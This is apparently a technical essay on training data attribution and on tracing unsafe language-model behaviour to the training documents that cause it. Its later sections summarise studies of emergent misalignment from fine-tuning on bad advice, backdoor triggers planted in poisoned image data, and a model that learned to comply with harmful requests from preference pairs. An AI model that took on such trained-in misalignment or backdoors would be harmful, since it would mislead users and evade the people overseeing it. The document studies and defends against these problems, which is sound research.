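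Working backwards requires the state at every earlier step, and storing them all would take too much memory. An algorithm called REPLAY stores only a few states and recomputes the others as needed. Attributing one output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC took 15 minutes for a single test image on one graphics processor, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But their running time hardly increases with more test images, while MAGIC's increases in proportion. This matters less to an investigator who wants only the average over 200 prompts, since the average loss on all 200 answers can be treated as one output.

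Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing a random 1 per cent of the training data and retraining with the same seed and data order. The rank correlation between predicted and measured losses was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. The best alternative reached 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and none did better than chance on Gemma-2B. Part of the gap probably arises because the test measures how one model responds, whereas researchers usually use TRAK and EK-FAC to predict an average over seeds.

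Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred initial steps of ordinary training make the rest of the run smooth enough for MAGIC. The scores then exclude whatever the model learned from documents during those steps.

### What a gradient estimates

An influence function is a derivative at the point where every document has a loss weight of 1, so it comes closest to the leave-one-out effect. The Banzhaf value averages over training sets that contain about half of the documents, which are far from that point.

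Suppose that several copies of a harmful document are the only cause of harmful answers, and that the rate is 60 × [1 − (1/4)ˢ] per cent, where s is the sum of the copies' loss weights. One copy gives a rate of 45 per cent, two give 56 and further copies add less and less. The values for each copy, in percentage points, are:

| Number of copies | Influence function | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
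| 1 | 20.8 | 45 | 45 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 28.1 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 0.0002 | 0.65 |

With two copies, the influence function is less than a fifth of the Banzhaf value, and with ten it is almost zero. All three quantities would agree if the rate were a linear function of the documents' loss weights. It is not enough for the documents' effects to add up when each document is either fully included or left out. The first row has only one document, so there are no interactions, but the influence function is still less than half of the document's effect because the second half of its loss weight changes the rate less than the first half does.

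Saunshi and colleagues note that in early experiments with several kinds of model, the derivative closely tracked the effect of leaving an example out. They also warn that later researchers used it to predict the effect of removing whole groups, which is a much larger change. MAGIC's derivatives are exact, yet its predictions become less accurate as the share of the data removed rises from 1 to 20 per cent, so a better gradient method would not solve this problem. Ilyas and Engstrom attribute the loss of accuracy to curvature, meaning that the output does not change linearly as loss weights fall.

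TRAK's target is somewhere in between. TRAK trains each of its models on a random subset, often half of the data, so its scores describe the effects of small changes to a smaller training set. Park and colleagues chose this design partly to deal with duplicates.

### The linear datamodeling score

Researchers usually judge these methods by the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced. It measures how well a method's scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of equal size, typically half the data. For a subset S, the prediction G(S) is the sum of its documents' scores, and the outcome F(S) is the output of models retrained on S, averaged over R seeds. The LDS is the rank correlation between G(S) and F(S) across the subsets. Researchers compute it for each test output separately and then average the results, so differences between easy and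 hard outputs cannot inflate it.

The test requires training many models. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets and five seeds, for a total of 500 models per dataset. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) points out that this much training may be acceptable for testing a new method but makes the LDS impractical for tuning one.

The LDS uses ranks, so it does not measure the size of the scores. Ilyas and Engstrom found that the predictions of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude, which does not affect their LDS. Because the subsets all have the same size, adding a constant to every document's score does not change the LDS either, just as adding a constant to every regression slope does not change the fit. A method can therefore have a perfect LDS and still be wrong about whether a document raises or lowers the rate of harmful answers.

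Even perfect weights may score well below 1. In the earlier example with two near-duplicate harmful documents, A and B, and a document of refusals, C, the best linear fit explains 71 per cent of the variance, so no additive prediction can reach a correlation above √0.71, or 0.84. Interactions cause the shortfall of 0.16. Training noise lowers the measured correlation further.

### How seed noise lowers the score

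Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, work out how much of a low LDS is due to noise. Let λ be the ratio of the seed variance to the variance of F(S) between subsets. Seed noise is unrelated to the predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. But it multiplies the variance of the measured outputs by 1 + λ/R, and therefore

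measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

The formula is exact for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Vary and colleagues convert between this and the rank correlation by assuming that predictions and outputs are jointly normal. In their experiments, the two correlations differed by at most about 0.02.

They estimated λ for three standard tests. It was 3.43 for image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for BERT fine-tuned on QNLI (a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question) and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Suppose that a method's true correlation is 0.50 in all three. With five seeds per subset on CIFAR-10, the divisor is √(1 + 3.43/5) = 1.30, and the measured correlation is 0.50/1.30 = 0.39. The other cases are:

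| Seeds per subset | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Anyone comparing the rows for one or five seeds would wrongly conclude that the method works worse on images than on text. Ilyas, Park and colleagues had earlier found that their datamodels' predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with single CIFAR-10 runs. If λ was similar in their experiment, the formula implies that the correlation with noise-free outputs would have been nearly 0.7.

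Noise explains much less of the shortfall for language models. Vary and colleagues measured a five-seed LDS of 0.464 for EK-FAC on WikiText-2, and correcting for noise raises it only to about 0.48. The rest of the shortfall must come from errors in the scores or from interactions between documents, and the LDS does not distinguish the two.

The correction requires at least two seeds per subset, because it estimates the seed variance from the variation between models trained on the same subset. Dividing the seed variance by R and subtracting the result from the variance of the subset averages gives an estimate of the variance of F(S), which replaces the inflated variance in the correlation. Seed noise always pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't bias a slope, so the earlier advice to train only one model per subset still applies when estimating slopes.

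Without the correction, an experimenter has to choose between more seeds, which reduce this bias, and more subsets, which reduce sampling error. Even with the best compromise, the guaranteed error falls only as the cube root of the number of runs, so halving it takes eight times as many runs, compared with four times as many with the correction.

Published scores typically use a few seeds and therefore include some shrinkage. For comparison with these scores, Vary and colleagues also estimate what a five-seed score would have been, using only two seeds per subset. The estimate was as accurate as using five seeds and took about two to five times fewer retraining runs. They tested it on large banks of retrained models, including 12,000 for CIFAR-10, and kept the seeds for the estimates separate from those for the reference scores.

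Vary and colleagues also correct the bias towards zero in rank correlations computed from few subsets. If the true value is 0.50, the average estimate is about 0.46 with ten subsets but above 0.49 with 100. Averaging over thousands of test outputs reduces random error but not this bias. With the correction, they needed 32 subsets of CIFAR-10 to match the accuracy of an uncorrected score from 96. They also report a typical error of 3.2 per cent with four subsets, but they averaged the outputs for each subset over 40 seeds, so the experiment used 160 trained networks.

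The other error comes from the attribution scores, which vary with the model that supplies the gradients. Averaging scores from several models raises the LDS for the same reason that averaging retrained outputs does. In most of their tests, Vary and colleagues used scores from two models to predict the LDS of a much larger ensemble to within 0.01.

### What a high score leaves untested

With these corrections, the LDS takes less compute and is more accurate, but it still measures only how well additive predictions rank random subsets. Heidari and colleagues show the limits of this measure when documents interact. In their example above, with two pairs of units, exact Shapley values give every two-unit training set the same total, so the sets can't be ranked by their predictions and the LDS, a rank correlation, is undefined.

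Heidari and colleagues also retrained small transformers on subsets of eight groups of arithmetic examples. A kernel datamodel's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the measured outputs. When they reduced the same datamodel to one Shapley value per group and added those up, as the LDS requires, the correlation fell to 0.39. A linear datamodel reached 0.34 either way, so by the LDS alone the kernel datamodel would seem only slightly better.

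Random subsets also seldom leave out every document in a chosen group. With ten duplicates, there is a 91 per cent chance that 100 random halves of the data will all contain at least one copy. If one copy is enough to cause harmful answers, the retrained models would then all give such answers at the same rate, apart from noise, and the LDS would provide no information about the effect of removing all ten.

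Even without interactions, a method can score well while missing the documents an investigator most wants to find. Suppose the ten most harmful documents each raise the rate by 3 points, and another 990 each change it by half a point, some up and some down. Scores that are exact for the 990 but zero for the ten would have a correlation of 0.86 with the outputs of models trained on random halves. Scores that are exact for the ten but zero for the 990 would reach only 0.52, so the first set would get the higher LDS.

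The tail-patch score measures how much the probability of an output rises when the finished model is trained for one more step on the documents that a method ranks highest for that output. It requires no retraining. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that tail-patch scores rose in line with the LDS for every attribution method it compared except RepSim, which ranks documents by the similarity of the model's internal activations and uses no gradients. Since the tail patch is itself a gradient step, the score may favour methods that predict the effect of such a step. It also measures the effect of further training on a document, which is not the same as the effect of training without it.

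### How far the methods agree

Because retraining costs so much, benchmarks often test whether a method finds documents that someone has labelled in advance. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, included two such tests, one on unsafe examples and one on facts, and a third test in which they trained models on the data that each method selected. No method was best at all three. In the test on unsafe examples, they hid fewer than 100 of them among 10,000 harmless conversations and used other unsafe examples as the outputs to trace. They then repeated the test with safety training examples, such as refusals of harmful requests, among the harmless data. These are some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random one would score about 0.01:

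| Method | Original test | With safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal activations | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Wildguard, a safety classifier | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The attribution methods often misclassified refusals as unsafe examples, presumably because both contain harmful requests. In the example with A, B and C, acting on this mistake by deleting the refusals in C raises the rate of harmful answers from 20 to 60 per cent. A classifier applied to the documents' text did much better than any of these methods. But it would not help if harmful behaviour came from documents that look harmless, which is when attribution is most useful.

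Gradient methods had more of an advantage in tracing facts when Jiao and colleagues changed names in the training text so that matching words no longer revealed the answer. With the small model Pythia-1B, LESS found 50 per cent of the relevant documents in its top 50 results, while a keyword search found 31 per cent. But with Llama-3.1-8B, gradient similarity and activation similarity both found about 63 per cent.

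Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, fine-tuned seven language models on five datasets and compared the scores from 12 methods based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings or word matching. The rankings from different types of method had little in common. They used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another would rank higher, a test on which guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 per cent only when both methods were of the same type. Across types, only word matching and embeddings predicted each other's rankings with more than 65 per cent accuracy. They did not retrain on subsets, so their results do not show which type is closest to the truth.

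Schoenegger and Roth found almost no rank correlation, on average, between plain gradient similarity and the influence function, yet the scores of one predicted well which document in a pair the other would rank higher. They take this to mean that methods can agree about pairs of documents without agreeing on the overall ranking. But they drew the pairs at random from the whole set, and two rankings that agree on 75 per cent of such pairs must be substantially correlated.

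A more likely explanation is that they fitted the prediction rule separately for each test example, so the rule could reverse the order of the scores. Two methods would produce this pattern if they ranked documents in the same order for half of the test examples and in the opposite order for the rest. The methods would often pick out the same documents but differ on whether those documents make the output more or less likely.

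## Setting up the regression for a safety-relevant output

Slopes fitted to retrained models have a clear direction because they come from measured outputs, but their meaning depends on choices the experimenter makes before the first run. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* is a useful example of these choices. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of an assistant giving wrong or unsafe career advice. The model then also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

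To measure misalignment, Paulo and colleagues asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions and sampled ten answers to each. Another model, Qwen 3 32B, scored the 440 answers from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned). About 45 per cent scored below 3, which counted as misaligned, compared with under 5 per cent before fine-tuning. They used gradient methods to choose which examples to remove and did not fit a regression to random subsets, but the same training and evaluation would suit a regression.

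### Choosing the output

The rate of harmful answers is the easiest output to interpret, but its threshold discards information. If the threshold is 3, a document that moves many answers from a score of 8 to 4 has no effect on the rate, while one that moves them from 3.1 to 2.9 has a large effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) tried thresholds from 50 to 90 on its own scoring scale. The rates changed, but the comparison before and after fine-tuning came out the same way. A single document's effect is much smaller than the effect of fine-tuning as a whole and could be more sensitive to the threshold, so it is best to fix the threshold before looking at any slopes.

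Using the mean judge score avoids the threshold. Paulo and colleagues report that it gave qualitatively the same results as their rate. But four answers falling from 9 to 7 lower the mean as much as one falling from 8 to 0, so a document that makes a model slightly careless can look as bad as one that occasionally makes it dangerous.

The third option is the log probability that the model gives to a fixed harmful answer, usually minus that of a harmless answer to the same prompt. This has no sampling error, because nobody has to sample an answer. But it may not track what the model actually writes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured three models both ways, after fine-tuning them on bad medical, financial and sports advice:

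| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers (%) | Shift towards fixed misaligned answers, 50 pairs | Same, 10 validation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26.8 | 0.448 | 0.290 |
| Finance | 34.5 | 0.470 | 0.296 |
| Sports | 27.3 | 0.412 | 0.290 |

The finance model gave misaligned answers noticeably more often, but the three models scored almost equally on the validation pairs. The medical model had written all the fixed answers, so the test partly measured how likely the other two were to use its wording. An experimenter using log probabilities should take the answers from several models and check in a pilot that the log probabilities rise and fall with the harmful-answer rate. It makes sense to record all three outputs, since each extra one needs only one more regression.

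### Floors and ceilings

Suppose a document doubles the odds of a harmful answer whatever else is in the training set. It then raises a rate of 1 per cent to 2, 45 per cent to 62, and 95 per cent to 97. The document always adds 0.69 to the log-odds, but the change in the rate depends heavily on the other documents, and a linear fit to the rate treats that dependence as interaction.

This is one reason least squares works better with a continuous, unbounded output. Another is that the sampling noise in a rate depends on the rate itself and is largest at 50 per cent, whereas least squares treats all runs as equally precise.

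The worst case is an output that never varies between runs, as happened with the images that all of Ilyas and colleagues' networks classified correctly. A rate over 440 answers is unlikely to be constant, but a rate over ten answers to one prompt can take only eleven values, and for a rare behaviour it will be zero in almost every run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) suggests sampling many answers to each prompt and recording the fraction that show the behaviour. If that fraction is too small to measure, the log probability of a particular harmful answer will still vary between runs.

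Log-odds also have drawbacks. They are undefined when no answer or every answer is harmful, which an experimenter can fix by adding 0.5 to both the harmful and harmless counts. The slopes are no longer in percentage points, and a document's value for the overall log-odds is not the average of its values for the individual prompts.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adjusts for ceilings differently, by dividing the rise in a rate by the largest rise possible. A behaviour that goes from 20 to 60 per cent scores one half, as does one that goes from 0 to 50 per cent. In a regression on one behaviour, this adjustment divides every slope by the same number, so it changes neither the ranking of the slopes nor the curvature near the ceiling. It matters only when someone averages several behaviours, because it gives more weight to those that were already common.

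### Judge error

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes affect a rate. Let the judge's sensitivity be the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity the share of harmless answers that it passes. Then

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, a true rate of 45 per cent is measured as 57 per cent, and a document that raises the true rate by 5 points appears to raise it by 3. If the judge is equally accurate in every run, all slopes shrink by the same factor and the ranking of documents stays the same. Dividing the slopes by that factor, estimated from answers that people have labelled, restores their size but increases their standard errors in the same proportion.

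However, the judge may not be equally accurate across models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to mark biology answers from two other models. The factor in the formula was 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. In biology, a correction that assumed the same factor for both could give a negative difference with high confidence when the true difference was positive.

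Models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint should differ less than that, but even a small difference matters. Suppose a document teaches a model to phrase bad advice more politely, so that the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8. At a true rate of 45 per cent, the measured rate drops by 4.5 points even though the model is just as harmful. To catch this, people should label some answers from runs with and without each of the highest- and lowest-ranked units.

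Some harms are also harder to judge than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harms such as violence. Paulo and colleagues checked their judge against GPT-4.1-mini and found a correlation of about 0.9, but two language models may make the same mistakes.

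### Prompts kept out of the fit

If an investigator selects the documents with the highest slopes on 44 prompts, deletes them and measures the improvement on the same 44 prompts, the measurement will probably overstate the improvement. Some of those documents rank highly only because of a quirk of one or two prompts, and sampling more answers to the same prompts does not correct this. The investigator should therefore set aside some prompts, with all their answers, before fitting and use them for the final test.

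Paulo and colleagues found that attribution scores computed from 22 of their prompts worked as well as scores from all 44, but they tested on the full set, which included those 22. Scores from one kind of question, such as everyday personal advice, also predicted misalignment on the other kinds, which is better evidence that the scores carry over to new prompts.

### Choosing the units

With single documents as units, the regression can in principle identify which document to read. It needs by far the most runs, and near-duplicates can hide one another's effects. Merging each cluster of near-duplicates into one unit avoids the second problem, but the slope then doesn't measure the effect of a single copy.

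Grouping documents by whole source, such as everything from one contractor, requires the fewest training runs and matches decisions that a company can make. But a source with a slope of zero may still contain harmful documents whose effect is cancelled out by its refusals. A large source may also have a large slope just because of its size. Dividing the slope by the number of documents makes sources easier to compare, but the resulting average may not reflect a typical document, because one document may account for the whole slope.

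Random groups are a poor choice because each one mixes the few documents that matter with many that don't, so the groups' slopes are all similar. Slopes are more likely to differ between groups if each group contains documents that resemble one another or that received similar scores from a gradient method.

### The inclusion fraction and the amount of training

A pilot with a few runs at several inclusion fractions shows where the output responds to the amount of data. In the career study, a random 5 per cent of the examples produced at least as much misalignment as the full set, while 1 per cent was too little. Half-size subsets would therefore all contain far more bad advice than is needed to produce the behaviour. Misalignment rates could still differ between these subsets if some examples are worse than others, but they would not show what happens when bad advice is scarce.

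Smaller subsets require more runs, but not necessarily more total training. If the residual variance stays the same, the number of runs needed is proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. Each run trains on a share p of the data, so total training is proportional to 1/(1 − p). Going from p = 0.5 to p = 0.03 takes 8.6 times as many runs but about half as much training. Scoring may cancel out this saving, because each run still has 440 answers to score.

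It also disappears if every run has the same number of training steps. Paulo and colleagues trained for one pass over the data in batches of 16, which is about 370 steps for the full set and 185 for half of it. A model trained on a smaller subset has therefore both seen fewer documents and trained for fewer steps. With thousands of documents and a fixed inclusion fraction, run lengths differ by only a few steps, which hardly affects the comparison between runs. With nine sources of very different sizes, some runs could be many times longer than others, and a large source's slope would include the effect of the extra steps.

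Repeating the remaining documents keeps the number of steps constant but gives each document more influence. At an inclusion fraction of 0.01, the model would see each remaining document about 100 times. Paulo and colleagues trained with and without repetition and found almost no difference when they removed a limited share of the data. But when they kept just the most influential 1 per cent, the model became substantially misaligned only if they repeated the documents.

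The right method depends on the question. A company that wants to know what its usual procedure would have produced without certain documents should leave the number of passes unchanged. Someone who wants to measure the effect of the documents' content should hold the number of training steps constant or replace each excluded document with a neutral one. Replacement avoids extra repetition of the remaining documents, but it measures each document's effect relative to its replacement.

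### Starting from a fixed checkpoint

These runs are feasible only because each one starts from the same pretrained model. Paulo and colleagues also used LoRA instead of training all the parameters. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) estimate in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* that 100 fine-tuning runs of a 9-billion-parameter model on 160,800 preference pairs would take at least 2,600 GPU-hours. At the same rate per example, one run on 5,900 examples would take about an hour on one GPU, while pretraining even a small language model takes far longer.

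The pretraining data is the same in every run, so the regression cannot estimate a slope for it. Its effects are included in the intercept and in the slopes of the fine-tuning documents, which might have little effect on a model with different pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activations on the evaluation prompts, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict its alignment scores afterwards. Part of what determines where the harm appears is therefore already in the checkpoint before fine-tuning. Attributing that part to documents would require varying the pretraining data.

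### A budget

If the true rate is 45 per cent and the 440 answers are independent, the sampling error of one run's rate is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 440) ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

The error is somewhat smaller when every run uses the same prompts. For instance, if half of the prompts had a rate of 80 per cent and the other half had a rate of 10 per cent, the error would be 1.7 points.

Seed noise and interactions add to this. Assume, purely for illustration, that the total standard deviation σ left after the linear fit is 5 points. A pilot would have to measure the real figure. With an inclusion probability of one half, a slope's standard error is about 2σ/√m after m runs, so if the estimate has to be at least twice its standard error:

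| Effect to detect | Standard error needed | Runs | Judged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points (a group) | 1 | 100 | 44,000 |
| 0.5 points | 0.25 | 1,600 | 704,000 |
| 0.1 points (one document) | 0.05 | 40,000 | 17.6 million |

Accounting for the number of units raises these figures to about 120 runs for 20 groups and 46,000 runs for 5,900 documents. At one GPU-hour per run, the first experiment takes a few days on a single GPU and the second takes more than five years.

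Judging four times as many answers per run would reduce the number of runs needed only from 100 to 83, because sampling contributes 5.6 of the total variance of 25.

A threshold of two standard errors is also too low for a search through thousands of documents. If none of the 5,900 had any effect, about 130 would still have slopes more than two standard errors above zero. Raising the threshold to four would make even one false alarm unlikely, but would take four times as many runs to detect an effect of the same size.

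An effect of 0.1 points is also large for a single document. Fine-tuning raised the rate by about 40 points, so if the 5,900 documents had equal and additive effects, each effect would be about 0.007 points. Detecting an effect that small at two standard errors would take more than 8 million runs. Regression on single documents is therefore realistic only if a few documents have unusually large effects.

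Grouping documents greatly reduces the number of training runs needed if similar documents are in the same group, because their effects add up. Twenty documents that each add 0.1 points add 2 points together. Dividing the 5,900 examples into 295 groups of 20 would take about 400 runs, after which the investigator could read the documents in the groups that add the most.

### Preference datasets as players

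Two recent designs keep the Shapley value but avoid most of the retraining by changing v. Both concern preference data, in which one of two answers to the same prompt is marked as better.

Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, value nine sources of such data. An exact Shapley value would normally require a model for each of the 511 non-empty subsets, but they train only nine models, one per source. They can do this because methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation) use a loss that depends only on how far training has shifted the log probabilities of the two answers from those of a reference model. If training on the sources happens one after another, each stage takes the previous model as its reference, and every stage reaches its exact optimum, then each source adds a fixed amount to an answer's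 log probability. The score of answer y for subset S is then

log p₀(y) + the sum, over the sources i in S, of [log pᵢ(y) − log p₀(y)],

where p₀(y) is the original model's probability for the answer and pᵢ(y) that of the model trained on source i alone. This equals the log probability under a model trained on S, apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to the prompt.

The outcome v(S) also changes. Tamine and colleagues sample 16 answers to each prompt from the original model, pick the one with the highest score for S, and average the ratings that a reward model gives to the chosen answers. They never generate text from a model for S, and there is no direct way to do so with their formula. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because if all 16 answers to a harmful request are refusals, the chosen answer is a refusal for every subset, and v will not show that a source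 teaches the model to comply.

Under the formula, a second copy of a source doubles the shift in log probability, but training to the optimum on both copies pooled would give the same model as training on one.

Real training does not reach an exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues compared the formula with models trained on three, six and nine sources in turn. For all four base models, the formula's error was at most twice the typical difference between two training runs with different seeds. Such an error can matter more than seed noise, because seed noise averages out over many runs, while an error in one of the nine models affects all 256 subsets that contain its source. For one very small model, they also found that sequential and pooled training produced models that preferred different answers in only 1.3 to 3.0 per cent of test pairs.

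### Training records as examples in a prompt

Song and colleagues compute v(S) without training a model. For each record in a dataset, they find the 15 records with the most similar prompts. Their v(S) is the log probability that a fixed model gives to the original record's answer, or to its preference label, when the records in S appear in the prompt as worked examples. They compute only v({j}) − v(∅), the effect of showing neighbour j alone. This is a semivalue with all its weight on the empty subset, the opposite extreme from leave-one-out.

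On 200 test records, this shortcut had an average rank correlation of 0.66 with Shapley values estimated from 20 random orders of the neighbours. Song and colleagues compare this with the 0.73 agreement between estimates from two sets of ten orders, but an estimate from all 20 is more reliable than one from ten. Correcting for the noise that remains in the 20-order estimate suggests a correlation of about 0.72 with the exact in-context values, so the shortcut is a rough approximation even to those. None of these figures measure agreement with values from retraining.

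The method takes only 9.7 GPU-hours to process all 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. It flags records that contradict similar records, such as a pair in which the rater preferred an answer that advised testing one's driving after drinking. A language model checked the flagged pairs and marked the label as wrong in 32 per cent of them, compared with 15 per cent of random pairs.

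However, the score that found these errors measures how a record's own label responds to its neighbours. The Shapley-like score, which measures a record's effect on its neighbours, did no better than random selection on HH-RLHF, although it did find errors in another dataset where people had graded single answers. Song and colleagues also retrained a model after deleting or correcting the flagged pairs. Its agreement with the human labels on test pairs rose by about half a percentage point, but they did not measure how often it gave harmful answers.

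## What retraining experiments show about the sources of unsafe behaviour

No published study appears to have trained a language model on many random subsets of its data and regressed a safety measure on the lists of included documents. Engstrom and colleagues define datamodels for any function of a trained model, but the ones they fitted predict loss. Researchers who study unsafe behaviour have instead scored documents with methods that need less compute, removed those with the highest scores, retrained, and measured the behaviour again. This directly measures the effect of removing one chosen set of documents. If the behaviour persists, it is hard to tell whether the scores were inaccurate or no small set of documents was responsible.

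### Datamodels that found backdoors

The closest direct use of the regression is in image classification. In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a trigger, such as a small red square, to some of the training images and often mislabels them, so that the trained network gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested eight such attacks on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each attack, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets and fitted a datamodel for every training image.

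The weights measure how much each training image helps a network predict the label of every other training image. Images with the same trigger help one another a great deal, so Khaddaj and colleagues searched for groups of images with unusually large weights on each other. They removed the 10 per cent of training images that appeared most often in such groups (20 per cent for one attack) and retrained. The new networks correctly classified 83 to 85 per cent of images with the trigger, up from 11 to 76 per cent, and lost 2 to 3 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. An earlier defence that does not use datamodels did slightly better against six of the eight attacks.

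This procedure can be used without knowing the trigger, because it needs only the networks' outputs on the training images. It assumes, however, that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence needs an assumption of this kind, since a trigger can look just like an ordinary feature. For example, a small change to a picture of another object can make classifiers trained on the unaltered ImageNet photographs label it "tennis ball".

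One of the attacks was a real case of saturation. The attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of the images, 2,500 in all, and the 1,250 or so in a half-size subset were already so many that adding more did not change the output. To check whether the weights still contained any signal, Khaddaj and colleagues compared the average weight of the poisoned images with that of the others in each image's datamodel, and tested how well this difference separated poisoned images from clean ones. The AUC was 0.61 for this attack, where 0.5 is chance, and at least 0.97 for the other seven. The AUC for this attack rose to 0.99 when they used subsets with 30 per cent of the images instead of 50.

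### Saturation in bad advice

Paulo and colleagues found a similar saturation in the language model OLMo 3 7B after fine-tuning it on their 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They ranked the examples with EK-FAC and removed a fifth of them in several ways. For each condition they trained 12 models, one for each combination of four initialisations and three data orders.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers (%) |
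|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| Random 20% | about 45 |
| Most influential 20% | about 40 |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55 |

Fine-tuning had raised the rate by about 40 points. Training on a random 5 per cent of the examples was enough to produce the whole increase, and removing a random fifth hardly changed the rate. If every example added the same amount, the random 5 per cent would have raised the rate by only 2 points, and removing a fifth would have lowered it by 8. The rate depended more on which examples the set contained. Training on the most influential 5 per cent produced a rate of up to 60 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the least influential 5 per cent.

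The ranking was also informative between these extremes. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples into ten equal groups by influence and trained on each group alone. The misalignment rate generally rose with influence, from about 20 points below that of a random tenth to about 20 points above it. Many of the most influential answers were absurd, such as advice to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. The least influential were often merely weak, such as recommending a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. But a language model's ratings of wrongness and overconfidence correlated only moderately with influence, and selecting examples by those ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did.

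Even the least influential examples are harmful when a model trains on nothing else, yet removing them from the full set makes the model worse. The rate therefore behaves more like an average over the included examples than like a sum. If it were exactly an average, a document's regression slope would show whether it was more or less harmful than the others, so a harmful document could have a negative slope. The data fit an average only roughly. An exact average would require the least influential fifth to produce a rate of about 5 per cent on its own, but even the least influential twentieth produced about 20 per cent.

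Under the same assumption, a document 20 points more harmful than average would change the rate of a half-size subset by 20/2,950, or about 0.007 points, far too small to detect with a realistic number of runs. If the units were instead Paulo and colleagues' ten groups, the most influential group would have a slope of between 4 and 5 points, which a few dozen runs could detect.

### Whether models agree on the harmful examples

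Fine-tuning on the same bad advice made all the Qwen, Llama and OLMo models in the study misaligned, but the rankings of training documents by influence differed between models. On a set of bad advice about cars, most pairs of models had rank correlations of 0.3 to 0.6. On the career and education sets, some correlations were negative. Rankings from different seeds of one model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so noise explains only part of the disagreement.

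Different models' scores could disagree even if the examples affected the models in the same way. Paulo and colleagues therefore retrained OLMo after removing examples according to other models' scores. These scores usually separated harmful examples from less harmful ones, but less well than OLMo's own scores did. Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results. Models from the same family did not clearly agree more than models from different families.

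Within the Qwen 2.5 family, how well gradient scores transferred between models depended on the pair of sizes and on the direction of transfer. Running the regression on a small model to save computation may therefore give slopes that don't apply to a large one. Running it on two models, with the same groups of training documents as units, would show whether the effects themselves differ, which can't be determined by comparing gradient scores.

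### Behaviours that filtering reduced

A company is more likely to face a behaviour that nobody planned than one produced by a bad-advice dataset designed to make models misbehave. For example, before preference training with DPO, OLMo 2 7B refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After the training, it still refused the same request, but complied 95 per cent of the time when the request ended with "no more than 50 words".

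In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced this behaviour to the 378,000 preference pairs used in that stage. Their probe was the average difference between the model's activations for its new answers and for its old refusals, taken over 150 harmful prompts on which it had begun to comply. They scored each preference pair by how closely the difference between its preferred and rejected answers matched the probe. In the five pairs with the highest scores, the preferred answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

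Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest, 8 per cent of the data, and repeating the DPO stage reduced harmful answers by 63 per cent on 120 prompts from real users. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by LESS, the gradient method, or by a language model that rated the answers' toxicity led to a smaller reduction. Both methods did better than the probe when the researchers removed the smallest number of pairs. Scoring all the data cost about $30 with the finished probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model.

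Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the same 30,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 78 per cent, with a small loss in mathematical ability. If the effects simply added up, reversing the pairs should have about twice the effect of deleting them, which would be a reduction of 126 per cent. That is impossible, so the effects cannot be additive.

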